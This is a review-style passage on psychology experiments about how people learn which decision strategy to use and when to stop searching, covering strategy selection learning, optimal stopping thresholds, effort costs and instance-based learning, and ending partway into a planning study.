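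Researchers learn more when they know what was in each box, since someone who stops after a high payoff and continues after a low one did not plan the whole search in advance. But this pattern fits both of the accounts that Bröder and Newell could not tell apart, one in which people switch between strategies and one in which they change how much evidence they demand. The groups of clicks that Krueger and colleagues found don't show which account is right, because their sorting method divides any set of records into as many groups as the researcher requests, even if the records vary smoothly.

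## Experiments on learning which strategy to use

Students in the Duke experiments searched differently when the probabilities were spread out, although nobody told them during the session whether their choices were good. They must have arrived knowing something about which strategy suits which problem. Payne, Bettman and Johnson thought people learn this from experience, but did not work out how.

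Later researchers proposed two main accounts. In one, people learn how well each strategy works in general. In the other, the 2017 model of Lieder and Griffiths, they learn to use a problem's features to predict which strategy will suit it.

### Rewarding whole strategies

In *SSL*, Rieskamp and Otto (2006) proposed the simpler account, *strategy selection learning*. In this theory, a person keeps a running total for each strategy she knows. Each total starts at a value based on her experience with similar decisions. Whenever she uses a strategy, she adds what it earned to its total, or subtracts what it lost. Her chance of using a strategy next time is its total divided by the sum of all the totals. She never estimates how much effort a strategy takes, so effort matters only if it reduces her earnings, for example when she has to pay for each fact she looks up.

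The strategies' starting totals determine how fast a person learns. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, gives an example in which a correct answer earns 7 pence and the totals for two strategies start in a ratio of 15 to 3. If the totals are 105 and 21 pence, she uses the second strategy on one choice in six. Even if the first strategy earns nothing more, the second strategy's total catches up only after twelve correct answers.

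In the first experiment by Rieskamp and Otto, people chose between two investments 168 times, using yes-or-no ratings, and learned after each choice whether they had won or lost money. The screen also showed each rating's *validity*, which is how often it points to the better investment when the two differ on it. The lexicographic rule, also called *take-the-best*, follows the most valid rating on which the two investments differ. This rule did best in one group's environment, and the weighted additive rule did best in the other's. In Lieder and Griffiths's reconstruction, the better strategy for each environment led to a win 92% of the time, compared with 58% for the other strategy. People initially preferred to weigh all the ratings, but over the seven blocks of choices each group moved towards the strategy that worked better in its environment.

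Strategy selection learning describes these results well. When Lieder and Griffiths fitted it and their own model to the data, strategy selection learning had less than half the average squared error of their model. They caution that both models assumed people used only two strategies. Their model had little chance to do better here, because every problem in an environment favoured the same strategy, so distinguishing between problems gave no advantage.

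Rieskamp also used the theory to reanalyse a share-picking game run by Newell, Weston and Shanks. Each correct choice earned 7 pence, and each of six facts about the companies cost 1 penny. Someone who bought all six could keep at most 1 penny, whereas guessing earned 3.5 pence on average. Anyone who weighed costs against benefits should therefore have bought very little from the start. Yet the weighted additive rule fitted early choices slightly better than the lexicographic rule, which became the better fit only with practice. By the end, 11 of the 24 participants were probably using the lexicographic rule and 9 the weighted additive rule.

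Rieskamp takes this as evidence against an initial cost-benefit calculation. However, the participants also had to learn which facts were most valid, and the experimenters revealed the order of validity only after 60 choices. With only two companies to choose from, anyone who chose against the most valid fact when the strategies disagreed matched the weighted additive rule. A person who relied on a single fact, but the wrong one, would therefore have looked like someone weighing all the facts. Some of the apparent change of strategy may just be people learning which fact to trust.

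### When the environment changes

If people repeat a strategy because it has worked, they should be slow to change when it stops working. Newell and Lee (2009), in *Learning to Adapt Evidence Thresholds in Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which Rieskamp moved people between two environments. In the first, the lexicographic rule was right 83% of the time and the weighted additive rule 60%, and in the second the figures were reversed. People who started in the first environment, where one fact was enough, mostly kept relying on one fact after the move. Those who moved the other way changed more, though they had adopted the weighted additive rule less firmly to begin with.

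Strategy selection learning predicts this inertia. Suppose the lexicographic rule has built up 90 points and the weighted additive rule 10. Each correct answer adds a point and each mistake subtracts one. After the change, the lexicographic rule still gains 0.2 points per use on average, because it is right more often than wrong. The weighted additive rule gains 0.66 points per use, but the person uses it on only one choice in ten. After ten choices, the weighted additive rule's share of the total points has risen from 10% to about 10.4%.

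Bröder and Schiffer found similar inertia in a game with three shares and four facts about each. Looking up a fact reduced the payoff by 4%. After 80 choices, the environment changed for half the participants. Rieskamp's reanalysis classified each person by the strategy that best matched their choices:

| First 80 choices favoured | Last 80 choices favoured | People using the better strategy in the last 80 |
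|---|---|---|
| One fact | One fact | 77% |
| Many facts | Many facts | 70% |
| One fact | Many facts | 27% |
| Many facts | One fact | 65% |

When one fact was enough throughout, 23% of people still weighed many facts in the second half, so the 27% in the third row shows hardly any adaptation. The 65% in the last row looks more like a real change, since only 30% used the lexicographic rule when many facts mattered throughout.

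Bröder and Newell report the opposite, that weighing strategies are somewhat harder to give up. The two analyses use the same data but different lists of strategies. Bröder and Schiffer included several ways of weighing the facts, while Rieskamp included only one. With more weighing strategies on the list, more people can match one. The data therefore show inertia, but they don't establish which kind of strategy is harder to give up.

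Researchers also disagree about its cause. Bröder and Schiffer think that people work out a good strategy at the start and then follow it as a routine without checking whether it still works well. Decisions took much longer in the first 10 to 20 rounds than later, and they did not slow down again after the change, even for people given a hint about it. Rieskamp replies that a single process of gradual learning can explain the results. In the unchanging environment where many facts mattered, the weighted additive rule came to match people's choices better only gradually over the first 80 choices, which does not look like an early calculation followed by routine. The faster decisions fit either account, because people also get quicker at reading a familiar screen.

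Gradual learning doesn't fully explain these data either, because people adapted faster than it predicts. In Rieskamp's simulation, someone moving from one fact to many would have needed about 100 more choices after the experiment ended before the weighted additive rule became the more likely strategy. Rieskamp tried reducing the totals by about 7% per choice, so that older rewards counted for less. This matched the average pace of change better, but for 90 of the 120 participants the improvement was too small to justify the extra assumption.

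### Adjusting how much to look up

Newell and Lee found much less inertia when they measured how many facts people looked up, instead of which of two strategies matched their choices. In two experiments, 59 students each made 200 choices between two fuel samples. They could run up to nine tests on the samples, and the screen showed how reliable each test was. For the first 50 choices, the most reliable test that distinguished the samples was as accurate as weighing all nine. For the next 100, it gave the wrong answer on half the problems, while weighing all nine gave the right one. For the last 50, the two were equally accurate again, and the students were not told about either change.

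The students ran more tests in the middle part and fewer again at the end. In the first experiment, 25 of 30 ran fewer tests in the last 50 choices than in the 50 before. In the second, where each result took three seconds to appear, 24 of 29 did. A few students ran more tests at the end. The delay reduced testing overall but did not make the students respond more strongly to the changes.

The increase is easy to explain, because students who relied on one test suddenly made mistakes. One student began running more tests after a single error. Accuracy doesn't explain the later decrease, because someone who kept running many tests would have been just as accurate. Newell and Lee conclude that people also monitor the time they spend and try out shorter searches. But every student went through the three parts in the same order, so tiredness or boredom could also have reduced searching at the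 end. A comparison group for whom many tests remained useful would have shown how much of the drop came from tiredness or boredom.

Newell and Lee think the students adjusted how much evidence they required instead of switching strategies. On this view, a person can adapt by running just one more test, a small change that an analysis with only two strategies might miss. The average changes in the number of tests were small, which fits this view, but occasional switches between two strategies would also produce small average changes.

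### Choosing a method for each list

To test whether people choose a strategy for each problem, Lieder and Griffiths needed problems that visibly suited different strategies. They used lists of numbers and two ways of sorting them. *Cocktail sort* goes back and forth through the list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. *Merge sort* combines short sorted lists into longer ones.

The researchers first timed 200 other people as they sorted lists with either cocktail sort or merge sort. If each swap counts as one move, their estimates of seconds per step imply that a fully reversed list of 64 numbers would take about 17 minutes with cocktail sort and 7 with merge sort. If only one number were out of place, cocktail sort would take about a minute and merge sort would still take about 7.

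In the main experiment, 100 people practised both methods on 11 lists and then chose a method for each of 18 new lists. Lieder and Griffiths told them they would have to sort one of the new lists with the method they had chosen for it.

| Type of list | Faster method | People chose merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Long, nearly reversed | Merge sort | 81.67% |
| Long, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 29.83% |
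| Short, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 27.00% |

Strategy selection learning keeps only one total per method, so it predicts that people will fail to match the method to the list. Cocktail sort was faster on most of the practice lists, so it should have had the higher total, and people should have preferred it even for long reversed lists. Instead, 83% of participants chose merge sort more often when it was the faster method than when it was the slower one. In simulations of the 2017 model, which predicts sorting time from a list's length and order, 70.5% of learners did the same.

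Shrager and Siegler's older model of how children learn arithmetic links strategies to types of problem. It reached 59%, but only after Lieder and Griffiths gave it categories designed for this experiment, such as "long and inverted".

The experiment is strong evidence that people don't learn just a single score for each method, but weaker evidence that they learn by the statistical process in the 2017 model. People who had moved a number through a list one swap at a time could see why a long reversed list would be slow to sort that way. They might have worked out which method to use from how the method works, even though the longest practice list had 32 numbers and the long test lists had 49 to 64. That would also explain how they outperformed the model.

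### Learning to think less or more

Two further experiments by Lieder and Griffiths tested whether people learn how much thought a choice deserves. In the first, 100 people had three four-minute blocks to earn points from sets of gambles, and could skip any set. In a quarter of the sets, every gamble gave about 1,000 points, so it was best to pick one at random. In another quarter, people lost about 1,000 points whichever gamble they chose. The rest had payoffs between −10 and 10 or between −1,000 and 1,000. Choosing carefully could earn points in the sets with the wider range, but in the same time a person could skip ahead to more of the sets that gave 1,000.

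People learned to think less. The share of sets in which they looked up any payoff fell from 37% in the first block to 19% in the last. They earned about as much per decision as before but made decisions faster, so they earned more per second. Boredom might also make people look up fewer payoffs, but it doesn't easily explain why they chose at random more often in the sets that always paid and less often in the others.

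The next experiment made it worthwhile to think more. People first played a mixture of gambles with payoffs of up to 10 or up to 100 points. After that, they always lost 90 to 100 points in most games and could win points only in the remaining small-stakes games. Between the first and last blocks after this change, the number of payoffs people looked up rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per small-stakes game and fell from 3.0 to 2.5 per game they were certain to lose. Their average winnings per small-stakes game rose from 1.93 to 2.42 points.

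Their total earnings per unit of time also improved, but this is poor evidence that they made better decisions. Players could not skip games, so they met fewer losing ones simply by slowing down, which they did, from about 13 decisions a minute to 8. The researchers also excluded 57 of 201 participants who could not report the payoffs accurately enough afterwards. Since players had to know the payoffs to adapt, this probably made people look more adaptable than they were. The different trends in the two kinds of game are better evidence that people were directing their effort to where it was worthwhile.

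### Mixed problems and mental arithmetic

The most direct test of whether people switch strategies from one problem to the next mixed two kinds of loan decision. In half of the decisions, one reliable rating outweighed several unreliable ones, so the lexicographic rule gave the right answer. In the other half, the ratings were all reliable or all unreliable, and the weighted additive rule gave the right answer. The two rules gave different answers on every decision, so anyone who always used the same rule would be right half the time.

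In an early version of the experiment, reported in Lieder and Griffiths's *When to use which heuristic* (2015), 120 people made 30 choices each. They were right 64.6% of the time and did not improve significantly. The 2017 version gave 100 people 100 choices each and more reliable feedback. They were right 76.2% of the time overall, and their accuracy rose from 70.4% in the first ten choices to 80.4% in the last ten. All the improvement came on decisions where one rating was enough.

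Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that one strategy could succeed on both kinds of decision, so this result may not show switching. For example, a person could weight each rating by how far its validity exceeds 50%, which is chance. Suppose a 90% rating favours one company and ratings of 60%, 57% and 55% favour the other. The weighted additive rule in these experiments uses the validities themselves as weights, so the company with the three weak ratings wins by 172 to 90. Measured from 50%, the company with the strong rating wins by 40 to 22. If a 95% rating favours one company and ratings of 90% and 87% favour the other, the second company wins under both weightings. A person who measured from 50% would therefore get most of the decisions right without ever switching. People were right 73% of the time on their first choice, which suggests that many already had a strategy that worked on both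 kinds.

Lieder and Griffiths also used simulations to test their model on mental arithmetic. Children learning to add small numbers switch between recalling the answer, counting out both numbers on their fingers, and counting up from the larger number. Over the first school years, they rely more and more on memory, while counting out both numbers becomes common and then declines. The model reproduced this pattern over 1,000 simulated problems, but Shrager and Siegler's model did so about equally well.

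The simulation also leaves out how children discover a strategy. The researchers added the two more efficient ways of counting after 90 and 95 problems, because children in an earlier study had taken about that long to discover them. *Task representation and individual differences affect strategy selection and problem-solving performance* describes a theory that covers this earlier stage, in which people construct strategies from the task features they have noticed and then learn which ones succeed. Someone who never notices an important feature may therefore never construct the best strategy.

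### Capacity, routine and the effort of choosing

In Beach and Mitchell's account, people take shortcuts because thorough strategies are hard work, so people with more mental capacity should need shortcuts less. Bröder and Eichler found the reverse in a stock-market game, where people who used a shortcut called the lexicographic rule scored slightly higher on an intelligence test. The researchers then noticed that this rule paid about 10% more in their game. Bröder later found the same small difference in two more experiments where it paid more.

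Bröder and Newell explain both this and the digit-counting results by arguing that, in moderately complex decisions, finding out which strategy works best is harder than using it. This also helps explain inertia, since a routine saves people the work of choosing a strategy again, but they don't notice when a different one would work better. In Bröder and Schiffer's study, a hint about the change helped only slightly, and people carried their old strategy over to a similar but different task.

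Despite these limits, people adapted well to environments that were new to them. Across 11 experimental conditions that Bröder and Newell review, the share of people using the lexicographic rule correlated 0.83 with the rule's relative payoff. But in every condition, a substantial minority used the less profitable strategy. The researchers could not predict who would prefer which strategy from 15 personality measures. Bröder and Newell suggest that habits from similar tasks may matter more.

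### Habit or problem-by-problem choice

Some experiments may have found flexible choice and others inertia because they gave people different information. In the sorting experiment, people could see whether a list was long and reversed. In the inertia experiments, the problems looked much the same before and after the change, so people could detect it only from their results. Someone who chose strategies by the visible features of the problems would also have been slow to adapt, because those features had not changed.

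How fast people adapt also depends on how clearly their results show that something is wrong. In Newell and Lee's experiments, the most reliable test suddenly gave the wrong answer on half the problems, and people soon searched more. In Rieskamp's experiment, the lexicographic rule's accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. Over twenty choices, that means about eight errors instead of three or four, which people could at first mistake for bad luck. Bröder and Schiffer's participants had even less evidence of a problem, because all three shares could pay similar amounts. It is reasonable to keep a successful strategy after a few bad results, but harder to defend keeping it for 80 choices.

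A person who looks at only one fact is also less likely to discover that the others have become useful, while someone who looks at all of them can notice that one would have been enough. Switching from one fact to many would therefore be harder than switching from many to one. Rieskamp's analysis suggests this difference, but Bröder and Schiffer's classification does not.

People therefore seem to switch strategies between problems when they can see a relevant difference and know, or can work out, how it affects each strategy. When they can learn only from their results, they learn more slowly and may persist with a strategy that no longer works well. A flat hunter gets even less feedback, because she never finds out what living in the flats she refused would have been like.

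## Experiments on when people stop looking for a better option

In experiments on sequential search, researchers set the value of every option and the cost of looking, so they can calculate the best time to stop and compare it with when people stop.

### The best stopping threshold

Bhatia, He and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Models of Optimal Sequential Search with Recall*, gave people a treasure hunt with 35 closed boxes. Each box held between 100 and 999 gems, with every number equally likely. Players paid a fee in gems for each box they opened. They could stop at any time and take any box they had already opened, which is called search with recall. The researchers told players the range and the fee.

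Suppose the fee is 10 gems and the best box so far holds 800. Of the 900 possible values, 199 are higher, and on average they are higher by 100. Opening one more box therefore gains 199/900 × 100, or about 22 gems, which is more than the fee. If the best box holds 866, only 133 values are higher, by an average of 67. The gain is then 9.9 gems, and the player should stop. In general, if the best box so far holds *z* gems:

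expected gain from one more box = (999 − *z*)(1000 − *z*) ÷ 1,800

The stopping threshold is the lowest *z* at which this gain is less than the fee. It stays the same throughout the search, because disappointing boxes and fees already paid do not change what the next box is likely to hold. The chance that a box reaches the threshold is (1000 − *z*)/900, so a player who follows the rule opens 900/(1000 − *z*) boxes on average, provided they do not run out:

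| Fee per box | Best threshold | Boxes opened on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 958 | 21.4 |
| 5 | 905 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 866 | 6.7 |
| 25 | 788 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 700 | 3.0 |

Over the eight fees in the experiment, this averages 9.7 boxes, or 8.9 if the player has to stop after the 35th. Bhatia and colleagues report a higher average, 10.32, partly because they list 12.55 boxes for a fee of 5, which does not fit their own threshold of 905.

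### Stopping too early

The researchers ran two studies and analysed 46 people in each, after excluding three who always or nearly always chose a box without looking inside. Each person played 80 rounds, ten at each fee. The first study showed the number of gems in a box as a numeral, and the second showed a pile of gems.

People opened far too few boxes, an average of 3.90 in the first study and 3.44 in the second. They stopped too early in 53% and 60% of rounds, and too late in only 3% and 2%. They earned 9% and 10% less than they would have by following the best rule.

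They still seem to have used some kind of threshold, because in 86% of rounds they took the last box they had opened. If someone decides in advance to open four boxes, like the car buyer in Stigler's first calculation, the last box will be the best one only a quarter of the time. People also opened more boxes when the fee was lower, so they did not apply one fixed standard.

The economists Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin tested Simon's idea directly in *Search and Satisficing* (2011) and found something similar. Most of their participants looked at one option at a time and stopped when they found one that was good enough, and the level they treated as good enough changed systematically with the decision environment.

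A stopping threshold is an aspiration level, so these results support satisficing as a description of what people do, but they don't show how people choose the level. Simon expected people to adjust it through experience, while a resource-rational model derives it by weighing the benefits of searching against the time, effort or money it takes. Both accounts need an explanation for why the level was so low in the treasure hunt.

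One possible reason is that little was at stake. The researchers paid for only one of the 80 rounds, at a cent per gem, so stopping too early reduced a person's expected payment by about a cent a round.

### What a hidden cost can explain

Suppose the fee is 10 gems and a player always stops at the first box with at least 700 gems. The best threshold is 866, so she appears to stop too early. But if opening a box also takes effort that she would give up 40 gems to avoid, she should choose as if the fee were 50, and the best threshold is then 700. Every threshold below 866 is best for some amount of effort, so a researcher who sees her play at only one fee cannot rule out that 700 is best for her.

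If the hidden cost of effort is constant, a single value has to explain the player's threshold at every fee. A hidden cost of 40 implies a threshold of 728 when the fee is 1, 700 when it is 10, and 598 when it is 50. If she instead used a threshold of 700 at all three fees, the hidden cost would have to be 49, 40 and 0 respectively, so no constant cost would fit.

Bhatia and colleagues used their eight fees to compare six ways of setting the threshold. Two of them ignore the fee. The others are the best thresholds for someone who has no hidden cost, who finds opening boxes effortful, who dislikes risk, or who has both of these traits. The researchers fitted each model separately to every person and allowed for random error. The table gives each model's AIC, a measure of misfit that includes a penalty for extra parameters, so lower is better:

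| How the person sets the threshold | AIC, first study | AIC, second study | Best model for, first study | Best model for, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, whatever the fee | 15,679 | 16,778 | 7% | 0% |
| Changes steadily with each box | 15,562 | 16,589 | 9% | 9% |
| Best for the fee alone | 16,846 | 17,406 | 0% | 4% |
| Best for the fee and risk aversion | 14,560 | 15,896 | 43% | 24% |
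| Best for the fee and effort | 14,552 | 15,735 | 11% | 28% |
| Best for the fee, effort and risk aversion | 14,207 | 15,558 | 26% | 26% |

Versions of these models with a different kind of error best fit the remaining people. The standard rule, which counts only the fee, fit worse than a fixed threshold that ignores the fee. Adding either effort or risk aversion improved the fit greatly, and adding both improved it further.

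The model with both reproduces the results closely. Its predictions of how many boxes each person would open correlate at 0.97 and 0.98 with the number they opened. But the researchers fitted each person's effort cost, risk aversion and error rates to those same rounds, so the match shows mainly that the model is flexible enough to describe many different people. Predicting rounds not used in the fitting would have been a harder test.

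The size of the effort cost is also uncertain, because estimates for the same players depend on what else the model includes. When effort is the only addition to the standard rule, the median cost is 11.49 gems a box in the first study and 15.10 in the second. When the model also includes risk aversion, the medians fall to 2.59 and 5.12.

The larger estimates are at least plausible as the value of a player's time. Only one round in 80 paid out, so 11.49 gems were worth about 0.14 cents on average. If opening a box and taking in its contents took two seconds, the player's time would be worth about $2.60 an hour.

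### Risk aversion and random error

Risk aversion could shorten search because the best box so far is certain and the next one is a gamble. In the model, *x* gems are worth *x* raised to the power α (alpha), so if α is below 1, each extra gem is worth less than the one before. When risk aversion was the only addition to the model, the median α in the first study was 0.81, which lowers the model's threshold for a fee of 10 from 866 to about 773.

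Nearly all of this fall comes from how the model treats the fee. It values the fee separately, as if the player were giving up her first 10 gems, which count the most. The gains from a better box come on top of 800 or more gems, where each extra gem counts for much less. As a result, the fee has the same effect as an ordinary fee of nearly 30 gems. If the model applied the same α to the player's total after paying the fee, the threshold would fall by only about one gem. The model's measure of risk aversion therefore mostly reflects an additional cost of searching.

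This may help explain a result from Schunk and Winter, which Bhatia and colleagues report. Schunk and Winter measured risk aversion separately by asking people to choose between lotteries. They found no relationship between these choices and how long people searched, and only a weak one between search length and answers to a questionnaire about taking risks. Bhatia and colleagues reply that people's attitudes to risk vary between tasks. That may be true, but then a separate measure of risk aversion can't be evidence against the model.

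Random mistakes also shorten search, even if people are equally likely to err in either direction, because a player who wrongly continues can still stop at a later good box, while wrongly stopping ends the search. Suppose the threshold is 900, which one box in nine reaches, and the player does the opposite of what she intends a quarter of the time. After each box, she has a 22% chance of stopping when she should go on and an 8% chance of stopping when she should. She opens 3.3 boxes on average instead of 9, and nearly three quarters of her searches end too soon. Mistakes alone do not explain the results of the treasure hunt, because the standard rule fitted badly even with random error included. But if a model allows for too little error, researchers will misinterpret some mistakes as effects of effort or caution.

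Since all these explanations shorten search, a good fit cannot show that effort is the reason. One way to separate them is to compare their effects at different fees. A hidden cost of 10 gems lowers the best threshold by 99 gems when the fee is 1, but by only 29 when it is 50. Risk aversion, as Bhatia and colleagues model it, has relatively more effect at high fees. Their results give the effort account little support here, because people opened somewhat more boxes than the full model predicted at the lowest fees, where a constant effort cost should shorten search the most. They suggest that people may barely notice a fee of a gem or two.

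A better test would vary the effort while keeping the fee fixed, for instance by making each box slower to open. Researchers could also measure how much people would pay to have a box opened for them, and put that amount into the model before looking at when they stop searching.

Bhatia and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of consumer choice in which Reutskaja and colleagues (2011) gave people a limited time to choose but charged them nothing for looking. People stopped before the time ran out, although more looking could only have helped them. This suggests that something besides money discourages people from looking longer, but it does not show how strongly.

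### When a refused option is gone

A searcher who cannot go back to a refused option has to think ahead, because the value of refusing depends on how many options are left. In *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior*, Baumann, Singmann and colleagues (2020) asked 129 people to buy plane tickets. In each of 200 rounds, people saw up to ten prices, one at a time, with no going back, and had to take the tenth ticket if they reached it. The prices averaged $180 with a standard deviation of $20, and people learned this distribution before they started.

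The best rule works backwards from the last ticket, which costs $180 on average. A buyer looking at the ninth ticket should therefore accept any price below $180. Half the time the ninth ticket is cheaper than that, at an average of $164, and half the time the buyer goes on and pays $180 on average. Someone who refuses the eighth ticket can therefore expect to pay $172, so she should accept the eighth ticket at any price below that. Continuing in this way gives:

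| Ticket | 1st | 3rd | 5th | 7th | 8th | 9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price to accept | $156 | $158 | $162 | $167 | $172 | $180 |

The best price limit barely changes at first and then rises quickly, but people raised theirs by about the same amount with each ticket. As a result, they accepted too readily at the start and were too choosy from about the seventh ticket on. At the ninth ticket they should have accepted half of prices, but they accepted 28%, the rate that a strict limit of about $168 would produce.

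On average, people stopped at ticket 4.7, slightly earlier than the best rule's average of 5.2. This average combines two opposite errors, so saying only that people search too little would be misleading. A constant penalty for the effort of checking each ticket would explain the early stopping, but it would also make people less choosy at the end.

Baumann and colleagues compared their straight-line rule with a model that gave each of the first nine tickets its own limit. The straight-line rule described people's choices almost as well, with three parameters instead of ten. A third model, which shifted the best limits up or down by an amount that could grow or shrink from ticket to ticket, fit 35% of people poorly, compared with 8% for the model with separate limits.

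People using the straight line earned only 6% less than they would have with the best rule. The line is also easier to remember, since it needs only a starting price and a fixed increase. This makes it a plausible resource-rational shortcut, but Baumann and colleagues did not measure how much effort it saves.

### Searching too long

A straight-line rule should fail more in some environments than in others. Baumann and colleagues used this prediction to test the rule in a second experiment, in which 272 people each faced one of three markets, where bargains were rare, moderately common or plentiful. A person following the best rule would search longest when bargains are plentiful, while a person following the best straight-line rule would search longest when they are rare.

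People followed the straight-line pattern, searching too long when bargains were rare and stopping too soon when they were plentiful. They lost most, relative to the best rule, when bargains were rare. This is good evidence for the straight-line rule, because the researchers derived the pattern from simulations and did not fit it to these people's choices. A general reluctance to search cannot explain when people stop, because someone who found searching tiresome would stop early in every market.

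People adjusted the starting price and the increase to suit the market, but the shape of their rule stayed the same. A third experiment, with 95 people and prices based on real products from Amazon, produced the same errors. The participants had not been trained on the prices beforehand, but the screen showed the average price of each product.

The same rule has to work when the spread of prices changes. *Adaptive behavior in optimal stopping search* (Baumann, Schlegelmilch and von Helversen, 2021) used prices that averaged $180, with a standard deviation of either $10 or $40. By the backward calculation, a buyer should accept the first of ten tickets at up to about $168 with the smaller spread, but only up to about $131 with the larger one. The work, which also covered changes in how long people could search, led to *Adaptive behavior in optimal sequential search* (Baumann, Schlegelmilch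 and von Helversen, 2023). The psychologists Erin Bugbee and Cleotilde Gonzalez cite this line of research as evidence that people adapt when the task changes.

People may also search for too long because they misjudge what is available. Someone who believes that $140 tickets are common will reasonably refuse one at $160. *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making* attributes poor thresholds to personal valuations that reflect what people believe about their environment. This explanation is sensible, but inferring the belief from the stopping point raises the same problem as a hidden cost. Researchers can check the belief independently by asking people what prices they expect, as Baumann and colleagues did during training.

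### Learning when to stop

People who misjudge a market should improve as they see more of it. *Learning When to Stop Searching* (Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, 2020) tested this with an online game that 6,537 people played a total of 48,336 times. Players could open up to 7 or 15 boxes, one at a time, and won only by stopping at the one with the most money. They did not know in advance how much money to expect, but the amounts in each player's boxes came from the same distribution in every game.

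When only one box remains after the current one, a player should stop if the current box is the best so far and in the upper half of the distribution, because the last box will then probably be lower. The standard should be higher when more boxes remain. At the start of a seven-box game, a player should stop only for a box in roughly the top 12%. A player who knew the distribution and followed this rule would win 62% of seven-box games and 60% of fifteen-box games.

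In their first game, people sometimes stopped too early and sometimes went on too long. When a box was below the right standard, they stopped about a quarter of the time, and when it was well above the standard, they stopped at most three quarters of the time. After a few games, their win rate was within five to ten percentage points of the maximum. They also began to open slightly fewer boxes, which suggests that they were mainly correcting a tendency to go on too long. The improvement looked much the same among people who played at least seven games, so it probably didn't arise simply because better players kept playing.

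Players learned even though winning or losing did not reliably show whether they had chosen well. A player who passes up a box she should have taken can still win by luck, and players who won this way in the first game were more likely to go on too long again in the second. By the fifth game, this early luck no longer made a clear difference.

Earlier experiments had found no improvement over many games, and people in the ticket experiments did not improve over 200 rounds either. Goldstein and colleagues note that participants in these studies usually knew the distribution from the start, which left them less to learn. However, one of the studies they list as finding no learning showed participants only ranks, not values. According to *Simple Threshold Rules Solve Explore/Exploit Trade-offs in a Resource Accumulation Search Task* (Sang, Todd and colleagues, 2020), people in that study raised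 their success rate from 26% to 35%, mostly by searching longer.

Learning the distribution of values cannot fully explain why people improve. Bugbee and Gonzalez (2024), in *Feedback Promotes Learning and Knowledge of the Distribution of Values Hinders Exploration*, gave 256 people 50 problems with ten boxes each and told about half of them the distribution beforehand. Both groups improved by similar amounts. Those who knew the distribution opened fewer boxes (4.19 compared with 4.57) and were no more accurate.

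Feedback mattered more. With no feedback, people opened an average of 3.77 boxes and found the highest one 36% of the time. When they learned only whether they were right, they opened 4.36 and succeeded 41% of the time. When they also learned where the highest box was, they opened 5.01 and succeeded 46% of the time. Someone following the best rule would open nearly six and succeed 58% of the time.

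Someone who stops early does not see what she missed, so she has little reason to think she stopped too early. Detailed feedback corrects this, but someone looking for a flat never gets it. Some early stopping may therefore come from one-sided experience rather than an effort cost, yet a researcher who fits an effort cost to these people's choices will still get a positive estimate.

### Whether people have a threshold in mind

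The threshold models all describe a person who compares each option with a standard. Bugbee and Gonzalez propose that people rely on memories of similar choices, an account called *instance-based learning*. Each memory, or instance, records how good the box was, how many boxes remained, whether the person selected or passed it, and how that turned out. A new box brings back instances according to how similar, recent and frequent they are. The person then estimates the value of each action:

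value of an action = sum of (probability of recalling an instance × its outcome)

Suppose a player sees a box worth 75 with three boxes to go. She has selected three similar boxes before, and her probabilities of recalling them are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Selecting the first and third was right, which counts as 1, and selecting the second was wrong, which counts as 0. The value of selecting this box is therefore 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If the value of passing, calculated the same way from her memories of passing similar boxes, is 0.5, she selects the box.

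Such a person behaves as if she had a threshold, because she selects any option above the value at which selecting and passing look equally good to her. A researcher could fit a threshold to her choices without discovering that she doesn't use one. The fitted threshold would also shift as she gained experience, without any calculation of costs and benefits. Bugbee and Gonzalez's computer version of the model correctly predicted that feedback would lengthen search and that knowing the distribution would shorten it.

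Bugbee and Gonzalez (2025) ran a later experiment with 143 people, reported in *Setting and Adjusting Thresholds in an Optimal Stopping Task*. Two groups typed in a threshold before seeing each box. For one group the threshold was binding, so the computer allowed only the action it implied, while the other group could act against its threshold. A third group set no thresholds.

| | No threshold | Binding threshold | Non-binding threshold |
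|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 5.08 | 3.55 | 3.20 |
| Highest box found | 46% | 38% | 34% |

People who set thresholds stopped sooner and did worse. Their thresholds were too low early on, averaging 66 in the binding group and 59 in the other group, whereas the best threshold for the first of ten boxes is about 77. The thresholds did not improve with practice, though people's choices did.

Bugbee and Gonzalez conclude that setting thresholds is an artificial constraint and not how people naturally decide. However, typing a number before every box is tedious, and this extra work alone would make people who care about effort stop sooner in the threshold groups. The simulated learner also did worse when it had to set thresholds, even though effort does not affect it, so the experiment does not show which explanation is right. A group that had to type an irrelevant number before each box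 would have helped to separate them.

Bugbee and Gonzalez also report that people with non-binding thresholds followed them for 20.7% of boxes, and were right 18% of the time when they followed them and 40% when they ignored them. The labels for following and ignoring the threshold may be reversed. Someone who paid no attention to her threshold would still agree with it about half the time by chance. The figures also imply that at least 56% of boxes reached the threshold, which is surprising when the thresholds averaged 59 and the boxes averaged about 50. The simulated learner's threshold is the value at which it estimates that selecting and passing are equally good, so its choices should nearly always match the threshold, yet the reported rate is 25.6%. If the labels are reversed, people followed their thresholds for about 79% of boxes and did better when they followed them, which would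 support the threshold models.

Sang and colleagues found a different mismatch between what people say and what they do. In their game, 191 students had 20 turns to collect points. On each turn they could draw a new card, worth 1 to 99 points, or collect the value of a card they had already drawn. Players should settle for lower cards as the game goes on, because a better card is worth less when fewer turns are left to use it. With two turns left, a player should stop drawing if their best card is worth at least 59, and with one turn left, if it is worth at least 50.

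The students learned to play nearly as well as possible, and a threshold that fell in a straight line fitted their choices best. But when asked afterwards what standards they had used, they described ones that did not fall. Response times gave the threshold account some support, since students took different amounts of time to draw new cards and to collect from old ones. People may well follow a falling threshold without being able to describe it, so asking them is a poor way to find out whether they use one.

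## Experiments on planning, memory search and visual search

People's planning can't be observed directly, so Callaway, Lieder and colleagues (2018), in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, designed a task that made its steps visible. Participants chose a route across a map, starting in the centre and passing through three locations, each of which added or took away 5 or 10 points. There were three possible first moves, and each path forked before its last location, making six routes. The points at a location stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, and each click took away 1 point. A click stands for a thought about one future state and how good it would be.

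The researchers treated the task as a meta-level decision process. Each of the twelve locations is either hidden or shows one of four values, so there are 5¹² (about 244 million) possible states of knowledge. They still computed the best policy exactly, using backward induction.

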